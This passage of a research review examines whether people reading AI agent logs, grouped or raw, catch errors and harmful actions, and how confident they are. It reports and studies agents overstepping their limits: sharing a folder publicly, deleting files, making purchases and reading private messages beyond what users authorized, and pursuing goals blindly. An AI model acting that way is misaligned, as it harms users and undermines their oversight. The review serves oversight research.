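Six of the 12 participants in the second study said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and so believed the answer. Another said they could have followed a similar process.

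But faulty runs usually look reasonable too. Suppose that the step labels look sensible in 95% of sound runs and 85% of faulty ones, and that half of all runs are faulty. A user who sees sensible labels should then lower their estimate of the chance of a fault only from 50% to about 47%. If the process looks reasonable, the user can rule out an agent that had no idea what to do, but the agent may still have misread a price.

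The process can still reveal some errors. One participant looked at the sequence of decisions and noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, which the task required. A skipped requirement like this may be easier to see in a short list of steps than in a long raw log, where nothing marks the missing action. One participant in Sheng and colleagues' study had never realized that agents could skip tasks until the layered summaries made it visible. Grouping may therefore help people find missing steps but make badly executed steps harder to find. A study that planted only one of these kinds of error would give a misleading answer about grouping in general.

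Participants' explanations also don't establish that the reasonable process caused them to accept wrong answers. They gave these explanations after deciding, and some gave the same explanation when they correctly accepted a right answer. Others pointed to supporting evidence, which can mislead people in a similar way, as it did when participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran tests that could not have exposed the defect. Matched pairs of runs would provide a better test. Researchers could give both runs in a pair the same labels and vary how sensible those shared labels sound, then see whether sensible labels make people less able to detect errors or just less willing to object.

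In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with five language models in place of human readers. Each model checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied how much the models were told about how an assistant had reached the recommendation, from nothing to a detailed account claiming that every requirement had been verified. With the reassuring accounts, the models still caught nearly every error, with hit rates between 99% and 100%, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity changed little, from 2.42 to 2.68, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning that the models flagged errors more readily.

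People might not react this way. Also, the review that revealed the error was always on the screen, whereas a grouped log may hide the evidence. Still, the experiment shows that the amount of detail can change a reader's threshold while leaving sensitivity almost the same, and that the threshold can move in the opposite direction from the one designers fear.

### When showing more made errors harder to catch

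An older series of experiments gives reason not to assume that raw logs are safer because they show more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone was shown the same apartments and predictions.

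The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see how the model worked stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. This effect appeared in the first experiment and in the second, which used lower prices. It did not appear for a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, or in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before seeing the model.

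The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. In a fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings corrected it less than people who didn't, as before. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly.

These experiments only partly resemble reading agent logs. Everyone in them could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, so the people who saw less of the model still had the clue they needed. In a grouped log, the clue is often hidden. The experiments therefore support hiding routine details when the sign of trouble stays visible, as in the label "Move to Accounts (1 existing file replaced)".

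## Finding harmful actions planted in the log

An agent can do everything the user asked and still cause harm. It may expose private data, go beyond what the user authorized, or leave a setting changed after the task ends. In one type of test, researchers plant harmful actions in the log of an otherwise successful task and record whether participants who read the log notice the harm.

In the invoice example, action 9 even helps the task succeed. The accountant can open the link because the agent gave access to anyone who has it. A user who phones the accountant to check will hear that the email arrived and the link works. But the link also opens the nine older files still in Accounts, which are unrelated to the job. The user never authorized the agent to share the folder, and the link will keep working until someone turns it off.

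Comparing the result with the request catches many errors, but it doesn't catch a harmful action when the agent also completes the task. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* calls such outcomes "unsafe success" and criticizes agent benchmarks for counting them as ordinary successes. They can happen even if nobody attacks the agent. *Just Do It!?* describes a benchmark of 90 computer tasks in which risks arise without directly harmful input. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, pursued the goal blindly at an average rate of 80.8%. A common failing was to focus on how to act and neglect whether to act at all.

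### Choosing the harmful actions

Real incidents are a good source of harmful actions. Peng and Li collected security advisories, reports of malicious add-ons, news stories and tutorials about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and change files on a user's computer. They recorded what each incident put at stake, the kind of harm involved and how strong the evidence was. They based their test scenarios on this collection and on interviews with 16 people. A team without such a collection could start from the high-impact actions named in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026): financial transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes (such as action 9) and messages to outsiders.

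An agent can cause harm by leaving something unchanged, such as a pre-ticked box on a web form that consents to data sharing. The log will have no line for the box, so researchers should use such cases only if participants can see the screenshots. Otherwise, readers of both formats will miss the problem, and the test won't measure how well either format works.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as harmful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, wrote a simulated day in which an assistant takes 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them. The other seven were "overreach", meaning that they went beyond those goals. In one condition, 34 people had to allow or deny every action, with these results for the overreach:

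| Overreach action | People who allowed it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 |

This rule gives a clear answer key, but almost nobody objected to the phone call. Counting every allowed call as a miss partly measures whether participants share the researcher's idea of harm. Excluding the call raises the share of overreach that people blocked from 59.6% to 67.6%.

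### Rating severity

Approval rates are a poor measure of how severe an action is. The same number of people let the assistant read private messages as let it buy the insurance, which could cost them only $12. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that there is a ground truth about which actions are risky.

People may still agree about what an action does. When Yan had three annotators label 120 software tools by the type of action they perform, agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Readers of the invoice log would probably all agree that action 9 changes who can open the folder, and disagree about how much that matters. Researchers can ask a separate panel to read the user's request and rate how bad each action would be if nobody noticed it. They should publish the spread of the ratings as well as the averages. The ratings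 can then serve as weights:

weighted detection = Σ sᵢhᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the severity of harmful action i, and hᵢ is 1 if the participant found it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a log contains four harmful actions of severity 1 and one of severity 6. A participant who finds only the four minor ones has found 80% of the harmful actions but has a weighted score of 4/10, or 40%. The unweighted score should appear beside the weighted one because the weights are debatable.

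Another option is to score participants against their own standards, which a log study could do by asking them to write down what the agent may touch before they open the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends having users record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. But participants may not stick to these limits. Yan asked people in advance about specific actions, and those who had said "never" to an overreach action later approved it in 24 of the 56 cases where they had to decide on it.

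Whether an action is authorized depends on the user's request, so researchers can easily create a harmless comparison by changing the request and keeping the log identical. One group sees the original request. The other sees a request to give anyone with the link edit access to the folder, which makes action 9 part of the job. Objections to action 9 count as hits in the first group and false alarms in the second. Because both groups see the same log, participants can't identify the harmful version from signs of clumsy editing.

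### When harm is rare

People searching images such as luggage scans miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The same probably happens with agent logs, although no study appears to have measured it.

Part of the effect is reasonable. Suppose that readers find harmful logs more suspicious than sound ones (a d′ of 2), and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of all logs are harmful, a reader with the best threshold for objecting would catch 99% of the harmful logs and wrongly object to 69% of the sound ones. If one log in 100 is harmful, the best threshold is much higher, and the reader would catch only 58% of the harmful logs and object to 4% of the sound ones.

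Real readers may also lose concentration, which would make them worse at telling the logs apart. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 25.2% of respondents said their attention to agents was limited or had declined over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Harmful actions are far more common in experiments than in ordinary use. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and all of Peng and Li's scenarios contained risky actions. In the developer sessions behind *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. This is only a rough estimate of how common harm is, because developers presumably wanted some of those commands and the patterns would not match a change of permissions like action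 9.

Testing whether people notice harmful actions when few logs contain them requires many participants. If each person reads 12 logs at five minutes each, and one log is harmful, an hour-long session produces one judgement of a harmful log. A team would then need about 170 people per format to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 65%, compared with 37 if each person judged eight faulty logs. The position of the harmful log should vary between participants so that tiredness affects both formats equally.

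### What a warning changes

Peng and Li told participants at the start that their job was to understand what had happened, what might be risky and what might need fixing. Their study therefore tests whether people can find harmful actions in a given log format when warned, but not whether they would notice them at home without being told to look.

Warnings can also be unintentional. The feedback that Dissanayake and colleagues gave between rounds may have acted as a warning, because people who have just learned that they missed something have good reason to look harder. Outside the laboratory, one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

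A warning may lead someone with an openable grouped log to open every step, which would remove much of the difference between the grouped and raw formats. Someone who sees only the labels can't look any closer, so a warning can only make them object more often, to both harmful and sound logs.

One solution is to begin with a neutral question, such as "Is there anything about this run that you would want to follow up?" Participants commit to an answer, then receive the warning and read the log again. However, after the first log participants will expect the warning, so the researchers get only one unwarned judgement from each person.

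### What participants are owed

Testing users without a warning requires researchers to conceal the test's purpose, so they owe participants an explanation afterwards. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* did not tell participants what the study was about, but an ethics board had approved the study and participants used fictional personal information. Yan worked without institutional support and had no access to an ethics board. Yan's participants consented to a study about collaborating with an AI assistant, the simulation touched no real accounts, and a screen near the end listed the actions the assistant had carried out. Peng and Li mention neither ethics review nor debriefing.

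The debriefing can start with a list of completed actions, but it should also identify each planted one, since participants could read the list without learning which actions were harmful. It should explain why the researchers could not mention the planted actions beforehand, and let people withdraw their data. People who approved something harmful may feel foolish, so it helps to tell them how many others did the same. If the log names a real product, participants need to know that the researchers wrote the harmful action. Otherwise they may believe that the product shares folders without permission.

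Some studies also use a pretend agent. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a researcher played a web agent for 20 participants and acted out normal, error-prone and risky runs. If participants in such a study believe the agent is software, the debriefing has to correct that too. Researchers should never plant harmful actions in a participant's own accounts, because opening a real folder to anyone with the link, for example, would expose real files.

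### The AgentTrace evaluation

The closest existing test of harmful actions in agent logs is Peng and Li's evaluation of AgentTrace, published in March 2026. In their earlier interviews, 12 of 16 interviewees recognized that agents like OpenClaw were risky but couldn't say concretely what an add-on could do. Interviewees wanted to find out afterwards what the agent had changed, and AgentTrace is a prototype designed to show them.

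The design's main view is a timeline that groups operations into expandable steps, such as "install dependencies". Four other views show the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it acted under, what prompted each action, and the changes that remain after the task. The timeline can highlight risky actions. The list of remaining changes also explains why each one matters and can suggest that the user review or undo it.

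Twelve people with varying technical experience took part. They reviewed three scenarios:

- An agent gets a Python project running. Along the way, it edits the settings that load whenever the user opens a command line, and installs packages for the whole computer.
- An agent installs an outside add-on to connect to a service. The add-on downloads further files and gives the agent more abilities than the task needs.
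- An agent automates a local service. It also opens a network port and leaves behind a configuration file and a background process or scheduled task.

Each person saw every scenario twice, once in AgentTrace and once as a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and scenarios. Sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes, so the six reviews took at most seven and a half minutes each on average, including the questions.

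| Measure | Summary and simplified log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Recovery planning (of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 7) | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Self-rated control (of 7) | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Self-rated confidence in judging safety (of 7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| "Calibrated trust" (of 7) | 3.3 | 5.2 |

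With the summary and simplified log, participants often noticed obvious operations, such as installing packages, but missed edited settings, open ports and services that kept running. Their recovery plans were vague, for example "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific files, packages and ports they would inspect or undo.

These differences are large for such a small study. The printed p-values are too low. For the factual questions, the test statistic of W = 70.5 with 12 pairs gives a p-value of about .01, not .003, but the difference is still statistically significant. It is harder to work out what caused the improvement.

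AgentTrace added information and emphasis as well as grouping. Participants named the list of remaining changes, the timeline and the permission history as the most useful views. Grouping may therefore have helped, but we can't tell from the study how much.

The baseline was not a raw log either, so the result is better evidence against short summaries than against complete logs.

Seeing each scenario twice probably distorted the results less. If people learned more about a scenario from AgentTrace than from the baseline, those who used AgentTrace first would have taken that knowledge into the baseline review and raised the baseline's score. AgentTrace's true advantage would then be larger than the reported one. Comparing only each person's first review of each scenario would show whether this happened, but Peng and Li do not report that comparison.

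The detection score is harder to interpret. Participants listed actions that seemed risky, unnecessary or worth inspecting, and the researchers counted how many of the planted harmful actions each list included. The results table has no false-alarm rate, and there was no harmless scenario, so AgentTrace may have made people better at recognizing harm or just more willing to call actions risky. Participants also rated their own "calibrated trust", which can't show whether they trusted the agent more when it deserved it.

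Participants missed an average of 1.2 of the five risky actions, even with five views, highlighted risks and instructions to look for trouble. People would probably miss a larger share if they were reading a week of mostly harmless logs without a warning.

### Supervising agents on manipulative websites

Other studies test whether people stop a harmful action while an agent is working. Their results don't apply directly to reading a finished log.

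*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) concerns web pages designed to steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different kind of manipulation, and the researchers rotated the order of tasks and conditions. They showed participants recordings of Operator to avoid delays and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, let it play on if they approved of the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

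| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

According to the text, supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but the full results show improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the results for individual manipulations are uncertain.

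People avoided more manipulations when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. They said they had been unaware of a manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trap they hadn't seen. A study that counts stopped tasks as detections would therefore overstate what people understood.

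Some of the benefit may also come from the agent, Operator, which the researchers chose because it had avoided more manipulations than the five other agents they tested. Comparing supervised runs with people working alone can't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of using a careful agent.

People may not recognize an attack even when they see it directly. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 39 people who used adversarial web pages themselves fell for many of the same attacks that fooled agents. Users may therefore miss a harmful action in a raw log unless they are also told what it led to.

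### Approving actions one at a time

Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, made the harmful action much easier to find. It compared three ways of giving an agent permission, with 113 participants in the United States who did not work in the software industry.

In the first condition, people approved or denied all 18 actions. In the second, a language model had already reviewed the actions. It had allowed eight and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. In the third, people set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". All three conditions described actions in the same plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

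| Condition | People | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 35 | 39.6% |

People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference from model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the own-rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

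The rules were weak mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants in all three conditions still reported a strong sense of control.

The people asked to approve each action provide the most useful comparison for log studies. They saw every overreach action separately, in plain words, and still allowed 40% of them. They denied only about 6% of the required actions, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but were reluctant to object. So showing people an action doesn't ensure that they will reject it. But approving an action in advance is different from missing it in a log. A person who allows the lounge pass may want one, and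 their approval authorizes the purchase. If they instead find the purchase in the log the next day, they can only accept it or try to get the money back.

### Fewer harmful actions or better detection

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a 2026 comparison of supervision strategies by Chen and colleagues. In that comparison, the choice of strategy mattered more for how often people encountered problematic actions than for how well they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but the gains were weaker once such an action was visible and people had to intervene.

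The share of tasks in which harm gets through depends on both factors:

harm = occurrence × (1 − intervention)

Occurrence is the share of tasks with a problematic action, and intervention is the share of those actions that the user stops. If problematic actions occur in 40% of tasks and users stop 30% of those actions, users fail to stop one in 28% of tasks. If a better plan halves occurrence, that figure falls to 14%, even though users are no better at noticing problems. Tests with finished logs hold occurrence fixed, so they isolate detection, which the supervision strategies improved less than occurrence.

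Chen and colleagues' qualitative results suggest why detection is hard to improve. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgement. The label "Send to accountant" doesn't show that action 9 is such a moment.

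## Whether grouped logs raise confidence more than accuracy

A grouped log could do harm even if people catch as many problems with it as with a raw log, because they might become surer of the judgements they get wrong. Users who miss a problem but feel certain will probably move on, when doubt might have led them to look at the log again or check the application. To find out whether grouping has this effect, researchers have to compare how confident people are with how often they are right.

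### Measuring overconfidence

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence are correct. The simplest measure of a mismatch is

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Here are some invented results for two log formats:

| | Raw log | Grouped log |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.85 |
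| Proportion correct | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Overconfidence | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Accuracy is 0.03 higher with the grouped log, but confidence is 0.15 higher, so overconfidence more than triples.

The last two rows concern a separate ability, knowing which of one's own judgements are likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between knowing how often they are wrong on average and knowing which answers are wrong. With the raw log, people are 20 points more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. With the grouped log, the difference is only 6 points, so doubt is a much poorer guide to which judgements need rechecking.

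The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong judgements perfectly, and 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all.

Someone can have no overconfidence on average and still be badly mistaken about their own judgements. Suppose a reader makes ten judgements at 60% confidence and gets eight right, then makes ten at 90% and gets seven right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero. But the reader was surer of the worse set, and the AUROC is 0.43. Expected calibration error catches this because it doesn't let the two mismatches cancel:

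ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in b − proportion correct in b|

Each b is a group of judgements with similar confidence, n_b is the number of judgements in that group, and N is the total number of judgements. The reader's ECE is 0.20.

All these measures depend on how many logs in the test are faulty. Someone who accepts every log as sound with 85% confidence is overconfident by 35 percentage points if half the logs are faulty. If only one in ten is faulty, the same person is right 90% of the time and slightly underconfident. Researchers should therefore report confidence and accuracy separately for faulty and sound logs.

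### Asking about each judgement

Researchers can calculate these measures only if they ask for confidence after every verdict. A good question is "How likely is it that your verdict is correct?", with answers from 50% to 100%, since anyone who puts a yes/no verdict below 50% should switch to the other one. Many studies use a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 instead. Subtracting a proportion from such a rating makes no sense, but the ratings can still show whether people were more confident when they were right.

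In *TraceMind* (2026), 62 people who had produced content with a language model answered recognition questions about it and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right 10.2% of the time at the lowest rating and 92.0% at the highest, so their confidence was informative. Yet they gave a third of their wrong answers (102) a rating of 4 or 5, and 36 of the 62 people did so at least once. A single rating at the end of the session would have hidden these confident errors.

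Sheng and colleagues, who tested layered summaries of agent logs, asked developers how confident they were once per run. Developers were more confident with the summaries, but their reasons had little to do with any particular finding. Some felt surer because they could see which parts of the run they had already explored. Others used the status markers to confirm what they already suspected. One said that with the chronological log, the worry of having overlooked a possible explanation "leads me to constantly check". Removing that worry helps if the developer has found the real failure, but otherwise the developer may stop searching too early. Confidence ratings for each reported failure, together with an answer key, would have helped to distinguish these cases.

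A rating of understanding is even less useful for this purpose because there is no right answer to compare it with. Someone who reads the three labels in the invoice log may understand what each step was for and honestly rate their understanding 6 out of 7, and that rating wouldn't be false. But if researchers ask whether the agent overwrote a file, and the person is 95% sure that it didn't when it did, the researchers have found false confidence.

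### The controlled Magentic-UI study

The most direct evidence about agent logs comes from the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company, who had not taken part in the earlier two, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct and reported their confidence after each verdict. Each person judged four answers with the existing Magentic-UI log and four with a new version, and half in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and the tasks that went with each.

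The new version kept the log and added an overview that listed each requirement for a correct answer, marked with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red X. The overview also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as which breed of dog to look up. Clicking an item took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely. They answered yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and explained their verdict.

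The table gives the main results. Effects are reported as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| | Existing log | With overview | Effect and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
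| Confidence, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The intervals are very wide. The interval for overall confidence runs from a large fall to a very large rise, and even the interval for how much faster people caught errors includes no difference. Only the interval for the rise in confidence when people accepted wrong answers excludes zero, and it does so barely. An ordinary t-test on the same averages gives an interval from −0.02 to 2.38 points, which just includes zero. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, although some may have come from the same person.

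The two headline effects on confidence aren't directly comparable either. The 0.56 appears to be based on the spread of participants' average ratings, while the 0.85 is based on the spread of individual ratings. On the seven-point scale, confidence rose by 0.43 points overall and by 1.18 points when people accepted wrong answers.

Working back from the table, we can see that the small gain in accuracy, from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48, came entirely from verdicts on right answers. People wrongly rejected two right answers with the existing log and none with the overview. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers whichever one they used, so there is no sign that the overview helped them catch more errors.

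The 1.18-point rise in confidence is hard to interpret because it covers only wrong judgements. Suppose ten people miss an error, five with a confidence of 3 and five with a confidence of 5. If a new display helps the five less confident people find it, the average confidence among those who still miss it rises from 4 to 5, although nobody has become more confident. In this study the number of misses stayed the same, but different people may have missed different errors.

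We can avoid this problem by averaging confidence over all 24 judgements of wrong answers, whether or not people caught the error. By this measure, confidence rose from 3.59 to 4.50, although people judged these answers correctly only about half the time. On right answers, confidence hardly changed (4.75 to 4.71).

As a result, they were no longer more confident when their verdicts were correct. With the existing log, average confidence was 4.49 for correct verdicts and 3.31 for incorrect ones. With the overview, it was 4.54 and 4.82. The difference in confidence between correct and incorrect verdicts therefore fell by about 1.5 points, with a rough interval from 0.1 to 2.8 if we treat all judgements as independent. This worries me more than the change in average confidence, but it rests on only 13 incorrect verdicts with one version and 11 with the other, and the researchers did not plan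 the comparison.

The study did not test grouping, because both versions divided the run into the same steps. It is still relevant because a grouped log is also a kind of overview, but people might react differently to a list of steps than to a list of requirements.

### High confidence in code with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues found false confidence without any change of format. Their 36 participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, the errors in the agent's code that passed the visible checks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. So 48% of all the tasks with silent defects ended with someone highly confident in faulty code. (In four of the 43 tasks, participants had noticed the defect but had not successfully fixed it, so not every failure was a failure to notice.)

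Participants were nearly as confident when they failed to resolve the defect as when they succeeded, with average ratings of about 4.05 and 4.25. They resolved more defects in the second round, after feedback on the first, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They were therefore less overconfident on average, but only because they had become better at the task.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were a more informative self-report. These ratings averaged 4.14 when participants resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily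 check more than others. A log study could easily add this question.

Participants reviewed code rather than logs, and they could edit and run it. The study therefore can't show whether grouping makes false confidence worse, but it does show that people can be falsely confident without a grouped log. If readers of a raw log already rate their confidence at about 4 out of 5 when they miss an error, a grouped log can't raise that rating much. A percentage scale would leave more room to detect a change.

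### A closer comparison of raw and grouped text

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared raw and grouped versions of the same record and asked readers how confident they were in each verdict. The record was a reasoning trace, the text a language model produces while working through a problem, so it contained no clicks or commands. A second model divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarized each phase. Readers could open the phases to see the original text. Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text, one as nested boxes and one as a timeline.

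People were no more confident with the boxes or the timeline than with the plain text. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 with the plain text, 5 with the boxes and 4 with the timeline. They correctly judged the model's final answer in 17 of 18 cases with the plain text, 17 of 18 with the boxes and 16 of 18 with the timeline.

This is mildly reassuring, but the problems were too easy for a good test. In one, a person sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total. A reader can do this sum without looking at the trace. Accuracy and confidence were both near their maximum, so neither had much room to rise. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a way around this by using problems that participants can't solve on their own, so that their judgement has to depend on the explanation. A log study could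 similarly choose runs whose outcome readers can't guess or look up.

Participants found the timeline easier to work with than the plain text, and their median rating of how logically sound the reasoning was rose from 4 with the text to 5 with the boxes, although the reasoning was the same. But grouping did not always help them find things. When they were asked where the model had become confident in its answer, 13 people found the right place with the boxes, 11 with the plain text and only 8 with the timeline. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw how often the model had rechecked its work, while most of the others linked clearer organization to greater trust. Grouping can apparently raise or lower confidence, depending on what it makes visible.

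### What makes people confident when they are wrong

Fluent labels are one plausible cause. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a setup similar to a label above visible details. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a function's output breaks some rule. Some assertions came with a plain English comment that matched the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or added one and left out another. A comment that leaves out a condition resembles "Move to Accounts", which is true but doesn't mention the overwritten file.

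The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and to higher confidence than no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). The rise in confidence is small, and the two results use different comparisons, so they don't show that a poor comment is worse for accuracy than none. But they suggest that a poor description can reassure people even when what it describes is on the screen.

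Hong and Roth found a larger rise in confidence. When people read a model's explanations before predicting its yes/no answers, their confidence rose by more than one point out of five, but their accuracy barely improved. On one type of question, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

People might be reassured by the amount of text rather than by how well it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people thought a language model's answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If length has the same effect in agent logs, the raw log might be the more reassuring format. But I doubt that the result transfers directly, because most lines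 in a raw log don't give reasons to believe an answer, as an explanation does.

In the same experiments, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more successfully when the wording of the explanations reflected how confident the model was. Log labels could also show uncertainty. A label such as "Send to accountant (delivery not confirmed)" would give the user a reason to doubt that the email arrived.

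Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks explain their results. The marks followed the agent's own account, so some were wrong. A user could easily take a column of them as evidence that someone had checked the answer. One participant was suspicious, remarking that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark. The study can't show how much the marks mattered, since the new version also had highlights, links and a list of assumptions. Testing the same overview with and without the marks would measure their effect.

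Participants in the earlier Magentic-UI tests often defended wrong verdicts by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants in the controlled study gave this reason less often, but when they missed errors, they were more confident with the overview than with the existing log. A reasonable-looking process is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the increased confidence. It could matter more in an ordinary grouped log, whose labels show little besides the process.

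Passing checks probably explain much of the confidence in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. The instructions warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but one participant still said of two checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the required check, for example by running an example or asking the agent to review its code. In 23 of those 65 tasks, however, the extra checking was too general to target any particular risk.

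In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. Testing a cancelled charge was a sensible way to check another requirement, but it could not reveal this defect. In five tasks, participants did produce output that exposed the defect but failed to recognize what it meant.

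Something similar happened in the controlled Magentic-UI study. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Checking one part may make people feel that they have checked the whole run. This could happen with either log format. The effect of passing tests could too, because a raw log also records that the tests passed. Fluent labels and a plausible process are more closely tied to grouping. A study of whether grouping causes false confidence should therefore keep check marks and test results the same in both formats.

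### When higher confidence is justified

Higher confidence is fine if people are also right more often. If accuracy in the invented example had risen to 0.80 with the grouped log, a confidence of 0.85 would leave overconfidence at 0.05, the same as with the raw log. Yan and colleagues found an even larger gain in accuracy with VibeTrace, so their participants could have felt much more confident without becoming more overconfident.

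Peng and Li's test of AgentTrace makes this reply more convincing because it measured both confidence and accuracy. If we treat the ends of their seven-point scale as 0% and 100%, confidence in judging safety rose from 35% to 73%, but stayed below accuracy on the factual questions, which rose from 61.3% to 84.7%. That conversion is arbitrary, but it shows that a large rise in confidence can also mean that people were too unsure to begin with. One participant said that AgentTrace helped them tell "what I should worry about", and participants did not say that it made the agent seem safe.

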